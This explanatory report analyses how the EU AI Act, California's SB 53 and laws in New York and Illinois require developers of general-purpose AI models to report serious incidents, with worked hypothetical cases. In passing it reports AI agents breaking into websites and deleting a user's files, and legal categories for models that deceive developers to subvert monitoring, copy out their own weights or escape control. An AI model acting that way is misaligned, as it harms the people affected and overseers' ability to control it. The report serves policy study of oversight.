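# Incident reporting duties for developers of general-purpose AI models

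## Reporting, removing and responding: three duties after harm

Incident reporting duties require a company that has trained a powerful general-purpose AI model to tell a public authority when the model has caused serious harm or, in some cases, shown a serious danger. The European Union included such a duty in its AI Act in 2024. California passed one in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have worked under comparable rules for decades. The AI reporting rules are separate from older laws on what online platforms must delete, which deal with a different problem.

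### From the developer to the person harmed

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls such systems foundation models. They take a great deal of data and computing power to make, so a few companies make them and many others sell or use products that depend on them.

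The developer is the company that trains the model and releases it or uses it itself (EU law calls this company the "provider"). An app maker builds a product on the model, usually by sending users' questions to it over the internet and passing back the answers. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own work. The user types the question. The person harmed may be the user or someone who has never used the system, such as a doctor whose face appears in a fake advertisement. One company can hold several of these roles. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observed that most developers also ran the service their users saw, but expected more intermediaries to appear, some combining models from several developers.

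In a hypothetical case, a small firm builds a health chatbot on a developer's language model, and a pharmacy chain offers the chatbot to its customers. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot answers that it is, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The customer takes both drugs for a week and ends up in hospital, having already pasted the answer into an online forum for heart patients.

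The hospital sees the bleeding but may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The pharmacy hears about it only if the customer complains. The app maker probably has a record of the conversation. The developer, if it keeps logs, can look for the same mistake in every product that runs on the model. It can also ask the model the same question again, and it knows whether its own tests had already found the weakness.

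Developers can also monitor their models in ways that nobody else can. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes automatic classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower ones that re-examine what those flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Using its own data, which no hospital or ministry had, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed signs of risk for conditions such as psychosis or mania.

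Still, the developer mostly knows about the failure and much less about the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The developer sees the dangerous answer but cannot tell what came of it, while those who could judge the harm never see the answer. Automatic monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues in which people, not automatic monitors, raised 38.3% of the incidents. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run a private copy, so the developer may see almost nothing of how people use it.

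### What each duty asks for

After the warfarin answer the law could ask the developer for three different things.

Reporting means telling an authority what happened. The authority can then investigate, warn other people and notice similar reports from elsewhere, but reporting does not help the person already harmed.

Removal means deleting particular stored material, such as the forum post or a saved copy of the conversation. It works when the material is in a known place and someone with access can delete it. Here that is mostly the forum's operator, and the developer has no access to the forum.

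Response means limiting the harm, repairing it and preventing a repeat. Wei and Heim define incident response as the actions a system's operator takes to mitigate the effects of an incident. The developer might retrain the model or add an output filter (software that checks the model's output and blocks some of it before the user sees it). The developer might also alert the app maker, which could then contact everyone who had asked about blood thinners.

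Fulfilling one of these duties does not fulfil the others. If the forum deletes the post, the model is still just as likely to give the next customer the same answer. Correcting the model leaves the post up. Neither step does much for a patient who has already swallowed the tablets.

The duties can also conflict. Sidhu and colleagues point out that, to work out why a system failed, investigators need records of what the user asked, what the system did and what its developers had recently changed. Users concerned about privacy would often want those same records deleted, but a developer that deletes them before reporting the incident may have little left to report.

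Platform law has mostly concerned removal, often with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The new AI laws mostly concern reporting. Response has received the least attention, though it is the duty an injured person would ask for.

### Hazards, near misses and harm events

How early a duty to report should begin depends on how far things have gone. Drawing on the research literature on industrial safety, Wei and Heim divide the life of an incident into four stages:

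- A hazard is something about the system itself, a condition it is in or a thing it can do, that makes harm possible. The model's tendency to get drug combinations wrong is a hazard even while the model is still in the laboratory.
- A situation is a hazard in a setting where it could do harm. This stage begins when the pharmacies switch the chatbot on.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances outside the system's control. The customer reads the bad answer, and the pharmacist at the till happens to notice the ibuprofen.
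- A harm event is one in which the system did cause harm. The customer takes the tablets and bleeds.

Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues" because they are standing conditions, and reserve "incident" for things that happen, namely near misses and harm events. The distinction matters in practice because people find issues through audits, model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, but notice incidents through their effects, which someone must then connect to an AI system.

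However, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard", according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD would therefore class the pharmacist's lucky catch, a near miss in Wei and Heim's terms, as a hazard.

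Real cases blur the line further. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task. Baude later got the files back. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the event as an incident, on the ground that the loss was real while it lasted, but one could as easily call it a near miss. (The statutes have definitions of their own, and most of them require actual harm.)

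Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. According to another medical estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI because no widely used system collects reports of near misses.

### Why make reporting compulsory?

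The basic case for reporting duties is that developers have information regulators lack. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but it cannot see an AI developer's logs. Regulators know even less about models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that regulators cannot independently find out which such systems exist, and learn only what companies choose to release. Bommasani and colleagues add that a reporting system lets a regulator learn of dangers it had not thought to list in advance, which is valuable when the technology is changing quickly.

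Better testing before release would help, but it cannot replace reports, because tests cover only the failures that testers have imagined. Sidhu and colleagues observe that once the model is in use, it may behave in ways that no test revealed, attackers try to exploit it, and people use it in ways nobody planned for. The developer in the example could check a thousand drug combinations, and some customer would ask about another. Wei and Heim go further, citing normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. The case for reporting rests only on the weaker claim that some serious failures get past testing.

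Companies might not report incidents unless required to. A report can bring fines, lawsuits and bad headlines to the company that files it, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to competitors who learn from the mistake. Wei and Heim found that fear of liability and uncertainty about the law are among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting.

American aviation is the best counterexample to the case for compulsory reporting, but its voluntary model has worked less well elsewhere. Since 1975, pilots, controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. When the US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, only 23 of about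 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better, because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models.

Mandatory reporting does bring in reports. By one estimate, device manufacturers that are required to report file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Mandatory reporting may also change conduct. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumers filed 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints, on average, because of laws that made companies tell the state's attorney general about data breaches.

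None of this evidence comes from AI, and some of it counts against mandatory reporting. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis, and acknowledge that other measures might achieve the same goals better. They also warn that reporting systems need different designs for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, since people report less freely to a body that can fine them. The case for mandatory reporting is therefore strongest for serious harm that a developer knows about and would prefer to keep quiet, and weaker for near misses, which the safety literature agrees people should be able to report without punishment. Bommasani and colleagues propose mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

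### From volunteer databases to law

AI incident reporting began with volunteers. Several projects to record AI failures have started since 2018 (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*), and the best known is the AI Incident Database. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented the database, which was explicitly inspired by aviation, as a remedy for an industry that had no "collective memory" of its failures and whose companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Anyone may submit a report, which editors then review, and most of the material comes from the press.

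By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database had passed incident number 1,800. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, used its records to show that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Such figures need careful interpretation. Atherton (2026), who writes the database's regular roundups, counted 148 new entries between May and July 2026 but cautioned that some came from working through older news coverage.

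The OECD's monitor instead uses language models to sort through and label news stories from around the world. By November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The hazards include Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany, so the total is not a count of AI systems going wrong. The OECD says the monitor probably captures only a subset of all incidents and hazards.

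Both collections depend on people disclosing incidents publicly, and those people often lack crucial facts. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, described how AI agents run by a safety-testing firm had tried to exploit Epoch's website. Epoch did not name the models or their developers because it had not independently verified which were involved. The database recorded the event, but its readers still do not know who developed the models.

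Governments have begun to require reporting by law. In 2023 China required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only China and the EU as having adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The American state laws came later. In November 2026 Australia's prime minister announced a regulator with powers to require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent broke into a health department website.

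*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI. Volunteers were still doing most of the reporting in April 2026, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

The twenty-jurisdiction survey found that each existing duty covers only what a single actor controls. In the warfarin case, the developer would at most report on its model, the pharmacy chain on its chatbot and the forum on its own service. No rule in the survey would require anyone to read those reports together.

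## What counts as a reportable incident

The developer in the warfarin case would probably have to file a report in the European Union, but not in California. Under EU law, the hospitalization of one patient is enough to require a report. California's legislators wrote their law to address disasters, and a wrong answer about painkillers falls well outside its scope.

### The EU's four harms

In the wording that Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of four harms, "directly or indirectly":

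- A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
- Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, suffers "serious and irreversible disruption".
- Someone breaches "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
- Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The harm must have happened. A danger is not enough, however grave.

The Act leaves many of these words undefined, and industry has complained about this, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The closest thing to an official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in autumn 2025. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools, and expressly excludes general-purpose models. But it interprets the same definition, so it is a sensible starting point for model developers.

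The draft defines causation broadly. A failure counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred in the same form without it, even if a human decision came in between. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. However, the draft covers only the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. This limit works less well for a chatbot, which people use for almost anything, than for a system that reads scans.

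The severity test varies with the kind of harm. For health, a condition that requires a hospital stay qualifies, as does a psychological illness that stops someone from carrying on with daily life. For infrastructure, the damage must be irreversible, such as when a utility has to rebuild equipment or a hospital permanently loses patient records. A blackout that engineers can reverse the same evening would not count, even if it affected millions of people. Damaged property must be unfit for its intended use, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

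Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" in three of its categories but not in the one for rights infringements. Read literally, it would make any breach of privacy law caused by an AI system reportable. The draft guidance narrows this to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. A court might still ask why the legislators left "serious" out of this category.

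For comparison, the OECD defines two tiers of incident. An ordinary "AI incident" includes any injury or harm to health, however minor, as well as harm to communities and breaches of labour or intellectual property rights. A "serious AI incident" requires a death, serious harm or a serious breach of rights, which is close to the EU list. A chatbot answer that gives someone an upset stomach is therefore an incident under the OECD definition but isn't reportable under the EU rules. The OECD's wording also covers the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems, and a "series of events" as well as a single one. The definitions can be this broad because they don't require anyone to report anything.

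### A definition for systems and a duty for models

Article 3(49) covers failures of an AI *system*, while Article 55 puts the reporting duty on the developer of a *model*. In the warfarin case, the system is the pharmacy's chatbot, and the language model is one component of it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, attributes the mismatch to the Act's history. The Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and did not adapt the definition of a serious incident to fit them.

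For most harms the gap matters little, since a model generally reaches people through some system. The Act's preamble also helps, because ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* states that a developer should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital guides interpretation but does not create duties by itself.

The gap matters more when a model that isn't part of any product does damage, or when the harm is to the model itself, such as theft of its weights (its trained parameters). The Commission has tried to cover such events. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents, LawAI reports. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the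 Act, does the same.

Neither document binds a court, and under the Code of Practice, the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 of the Act defines, including "serious incident". A reluctant developer could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach that caused none of the four harms is not a serious incident, even if the Code lists it as one. LawAI responds that EU courts interpret a rule in light of its purpose, which here is to tell the regulator about systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. That seems the better reading, and the Commission says it will enforce the law on that basis, but a court would have to accept that the definition covers a cybersecurity category it does not mention.

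### California's four categories

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires reports of "critical safety incidents" involving a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. There are four kinds:

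- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- "Loss of control" of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

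One injured person is enough in the weight-theft and loss-of-control categories, although the statute does not define loss of control. Only the deception category covers an event that has hurt nobody, and its conditions are hard to satisfy together. Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to establish if it depends on what an AI agent intended or hid. Increased catastrophic risk, which is also required, may be even harder to establish, since nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes it somewhat more dangerous. In August 2026 a state emergency services official said a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local.

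"Catastrophic risk" has a long definition of its own. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm, and every one of these conditions must hold:

1. The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or it destroys or damages property at a cost of over $1 billion.
2. It arises from "a single incident".
3. In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

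The risk does not count if the model only repeats information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either.

If a criminal sets an AI agent to attack a hospital network unsupervised, and 50 patients die but nobody else is seriously injured, the event is one death short of the threshold. Another $900 million in damage would not change this, because the casualty and damage thresholds are alternatives and the two kinds of harm are not added together. If the criminal had supervised the agent throughout, the attack would not meet the definition's requirement of an unsupervised cyberattack, however many people died.

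The figure of 50 is a compromise. The California Assembly's analyses of the bill gave a threshold of more than 100 deaths in July 2025 and more than 50 by September. New York's law changed similarly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version tied safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the state then adopted California's definition.

### Four hard cases

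California would not require a report in any of the following four cases. The result under EU law varies, and the text of the Act is enough to determine it in only one case.

In the first case, a teenager confides in a chatbot for months and then dies by suicide. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes several such deaths reported between 2024 and 2026, some after thousands of messages, and lawsuits alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. A death plainly meets the EU's severity test, so the remaining question is whether the chatbot "directly or indirectly" led to it. Suicide has many causes, and a developer may never be certain that the conversations were one of them, but under the Code of Practice it should report when it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The developer also could not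 easily call the use unexpected, since Mengesha and colleagues observe that people already turn to general-purpose chatbots as health tools by default. The case is therefore reportable in the EU once the developer learns of the death and has grounds to suspect a link.

In California, a user's suicide that a chatbot encouraged is not a reportable incident. One death is far short of 50, and encouraging suicide is not on the list of things the model must do for an incident to count. The best argument for a report would be that the developer had lost control of the model, but "loss of control" would have to be read very broadly to include a chatbot that answers its user's messages, however badly, because it is still doing what the developer deployed it to do.

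In the second case, a chatbot is asked about a named schoolteacher and invents a fraud conviction, which the teacher's employer reads. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so this may well breach an obligation that protects a fundamental right, which could be enough under the literal text of Article 3(49). It is not enough under the Commission's draft reading, because one teacher is not "a large scale". The incident is therefore probably not reportable in the EU, unless the accusation seriously harms the teacher's health, in which case the health category could apply instead. It is clearly not reportable in California, because nobody has suffered bodily injury and inventing a conviction is not among the three kinds of conduct.

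Thousands of sexualised images of real people, made with an image generator without their consent, are a stronger case for a report in the EU. They are probably reportable as a breach of "fundamental rights", which the draft guidance interprets as a breach "on a large scale". The number of victims meets that threshold, and the interference with privacy and dignity is severe. Article 3(49) requires only that the system led to the breach, even if someone other than the developer broke the law. A developer would also struggle to call the misuse unforeseeable, because the Code of Practice lists non-consensual intimate images among the risks that developers should consider.

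In California, the case would be excluded even if more than 50 victims suffered psychological harm that a court accepted as "serious injury". The law's list of conduct covers weapons, certain unsupervised crimes and escape from control, and making the images is none of these. A lower threshold would therefore not change the result.

In the last case, hackers copy a frontier model's weights but have not yet used them. Nobody is hurt, and the developer still has its own copy. This is hard to call "serious harm to property" under Article 3(49), since the draft guidance requires damage that leaves the property unfit for use, and LawAI thinks the term refers to physical objects. The definition alone therefore suggests that the developer need not report the theft. But the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both list the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which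 suggests that it must. A developer that has signed the Code should report. One that has not signed and doesn't report would be relying on a court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

California's rules explicitly mention stolen weights, but require a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a model copied itself out and deceived its developer in the process, the developer might have to report it sooner, under the deception category. If people stole the weights, the state might not learn of the theft until someone had been hurt, when it would be too late to warn anybody.

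### Should near misses count?

The case of the stolen weights is the best argument for including events that have not yet caused harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law covers only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will learn little from reports that it would not find out anyway. They also consider the deception category circular, because a developer must judge whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, but often nobody can judge this without the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

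In SB 53's preamble, the California Legislature declared that timely reports would keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But three of the four categories in the law's definition of a reportable incident require an injury, which makes the definition poorly suited to detecting emerging risks.

The standard objection to requiring near-miss reports is that authorities would receive more than they could handle, and the numbers make this a serious concern. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, near misses could include every dangerous medical answer that a user ignored. OpenAI's mental health estimate covers about 500,000 users a week. If one in a hundred of them received an answer that could have led to serious harm, OpenAI alone would have 5,000 near misses to report each week. Developers already have trouble handling their own alerts. Sidhu and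 colleagues note that staff must regularly sort and validate what automatic monitors flag, and that this burden may grow as systems do.

But this is an objection to a general duty to report near misses, and the main proposals are narrower. LawAI recommends that California list particular events and require a report whenever one occurs, whether or not anyone is harmed:

- unauthorised access to, or copying of, unreleased model weights
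- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

A developer can tell whether most of these events have happened without first estimating the risk of catastrophe. They should also be much rarer than bad answers. However, "getting around controls" would need careful drafting, because a model that finds a trivial loophole in a test has arguably gotten around controls.

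LawAI would add a catch-all for near misses that the developer itself believes bear materially on public safety, public health or national security. Since the test is the developer's own belief, it creates little legal uncertainty. But it also rewards developers for not looking for incidents, so LawAI pairs its wider definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. For the EU, it makes a more modest proposal to require reporting of near misses that indicate a material increase in the systemic risk from a model. That test requires a judgement similar to the one that makes California's deception category so hard to apply.

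For the more common near misses, totals may be more useful than individual reports. The Code of Practice partly provides for this. Signatories should consider near misses in their own risk assessments, and when they report a serious incident they should include related patterns, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". But this means the AI Office receives the pattern only after a serious incident has occurred. A periodic summary would avoid that delay without requiring a separate report for every near miss. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many less urgent events, and would let companies anonymise and aggregate what they submit.

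Requiring a separate report for every dangerous answer would therefore produce too many reports, but requiring reports only for a short list of rare events would not. California may soon adopt such a list. Executive order N-9-26 has directed a state agency to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control like that in the Hugging Face breach.

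### One incident, many or none

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells 100,000 customers to take slightly too much of a painkiller, and each has stomach pain for a day. Is that one incident, 100,000 incidents or none? Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems, along with whether a recurring failure is a new incident each time.

Under the EU definition, 100,000 customers with stomach aches would probably not amount to a reportable incident. The health category concerns "a person's health", and no individual customer has suffered serious harm. However, according to a footnote in the draft guidance, assessments of seriousness should generally take account of the scale and scope of the harm. An authority could use that to count the stomach aches together, although all the draft's examples of serious health harm are conditions that one patient could have. For the rights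 category, the draft requires that large numbers of people be affected, so the grave defamation of one teacher can also fall outside the definition.

EU law has a concept for harm to many people across several countries, the "widespread infringement", but it would not make this case reportable. The concept belongs to the rules for high-risk systems, and the draft treats it as a reason to report faster when an event is already a serious incident.

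California's SB 53 is hard to apply here because it does not define "a single incident". For example, an unsupervised AI agent could trick two million people into sending it $1,000 each. Theft by false pretence is on the statute's list, and the total loss of $2 billion is twice the threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident. But if each victim is a separate incident, the largest loss is $1,000 and nothing is reportable. Treating the campaign as one incident is more sensible, because one agent pursued one scheme. That is less obvious if the thefts come from thousands of copies of the model, run by different customers, that share the same weakness. The OECD's phrase "series of events" would cover that case more easily.

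The Code of Practice lets a developer include similar serious incidents in the report of the first one if they occur within the reporting period. This does not help with the painkiller case, because each incident has to be serious before a developer can group it.

The choice of unit also determines what the statistics show. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm by a US user, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. But some entries described one person and others a whole population, among them an OpenAI statement about its users. When they estimated the number of harmful conversations behind the entries, the total went from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Both comparisons use the same records, and neither shows how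 fast the real problem grew. (Three of the 2025 entries were safety tests, with no suicidal user at all.)

They propose that an analyst first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period, and then estimate separately how much harm occurred and how many people were exposed. Without an estimate of exposure, a rise in reports could mean that chatbots had become more dangerous, that more people were using them or that journalists had become more interested.

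A reporting law could borrow the idea by requiring one report for each underlying fault, with an estimate of how many people the fault affected and how badly. The reporting threshold could then depend on the total harm as well as the worst individual case. The painkiller error would be one incident with 100,000 victims, and a regulator could decide whether it was serious enough to pursue. But developers often do not know at first whether two bad answers have the same cause, so they would have to group similar failures provisionally and correct the groups as they investigated.

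## Who must report, to whom, how soon and in what detail

As of December 2026, the EU and California have incident reporting duties in force for developers of the most capable models. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027, and China has had a different kind of duty since 2023. The European and American deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but they are hard to compare because the reporting period starts at a different moment under each law.

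### The EU duty on model developers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's published answers about the Act, these are the most advanced models at any given time and any others with an equivalent impact. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The company's size is irrelevant. A firm that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model generally has no duty under Article 55, so in the warfarin case the model's developer would report, not the app maker.

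The developer must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days.

The numbers are in Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice. A developer that has signed the Code must send an initial report within:

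- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

A developer has twice as long to report a death as a theft of model weights, probably because a breach or a failing power grid can get worse by the hour and an early warning may still limit the damage. The deadlines do not apply in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

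The initial report has seven parts: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's role, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends that the authorities take. The developer notes anything it does not yet know. It can submit two harder items later: a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed, and any related pattern it has found in its monitoring.

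The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code does not require anyone else to confirm this, so in practice the developer decides when the 60 days begin. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

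On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The form's fields follow Commitment 9. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This flaw is small but awkward for an office that may receive several reports on the same incident.

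The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. There is reason to doubt it, because a root cause analysis that lists failed safeguards would help an injured person's lawyer, and the Commission cannot decide how a national court will treat it in a claim for damages.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Those that have not must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In theory, their only deadline is to report "without undue delay". But a developer that took two months to report a death would struggle to justify the delay when competitors that signed the Code can report one within ten days.

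The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that breaks them intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

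The AI Office describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", so it will probably meet with a developer that files a report late before it considers a fine.

### Article 73 is a separate duty

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It is easy to confuse with Article 55 because both use the same definition of a serious incident and some of the same deadlines. The European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires these providers to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. They generally have 15 days, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

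Article 73 is stricter than the model rules in two ways. Until the provider has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Article 55 and Commitment 9 contain neither requirement, so a model developer can retrain a faulty model before any outsider has examined it, and the AI Office has no deadline for acting on a report.

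The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, changed who receives some reports under Article 73. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, reports about that system now usually go to the AI Office, which passes them on to the national authority. The deadlines did not change. The regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 73 applies to few systems until then.

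The amendments appear to have left the duty on model developers unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to them, lists 11 changes and concludes that they rolled back nothing already in force, which would include Article 55. The fines in Article 101 are also unchanged.

### California, and whether small developers count

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a "frontier developer" must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most critical safety incidents involve harm that has already happened, so the 24-hour rule mainly helps prevent further harm.

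The report to California can be as short as a paragraph. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not cover the cause, the victims or what the developer has done since. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to. The EU would eventually receive a root cause analysis of the same incident.

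Law firms disagree about which developers must report incidents under these state laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists incident reporting among the duties of "large frontier developers" in California, New York and Illinois. These are companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois reporting duty as applying to any frontier developer.

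In California, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to report incidents, whatever its revenue. The statute's provision on incident reports refers to a "frontier developer", while its provision on summaries of the risks from internal use refers to a "large frontier developer", and the difference is evidently deliberate.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. This may affect very few companies, because training runs large enough to trigger the reporting duty are expensive, though a well-funded start-up could have the computing power long before its revenue reached $500 million.

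### New York and Illinois give developers three days

New York's amended RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules" in California, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The most important difference for incident reporting is the deadline. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Reports will go to a new oversight office, which *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) treats as part of New York's particular contribution to the three state laws. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

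Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text of the bill in May, requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. As in California, the deadline is 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

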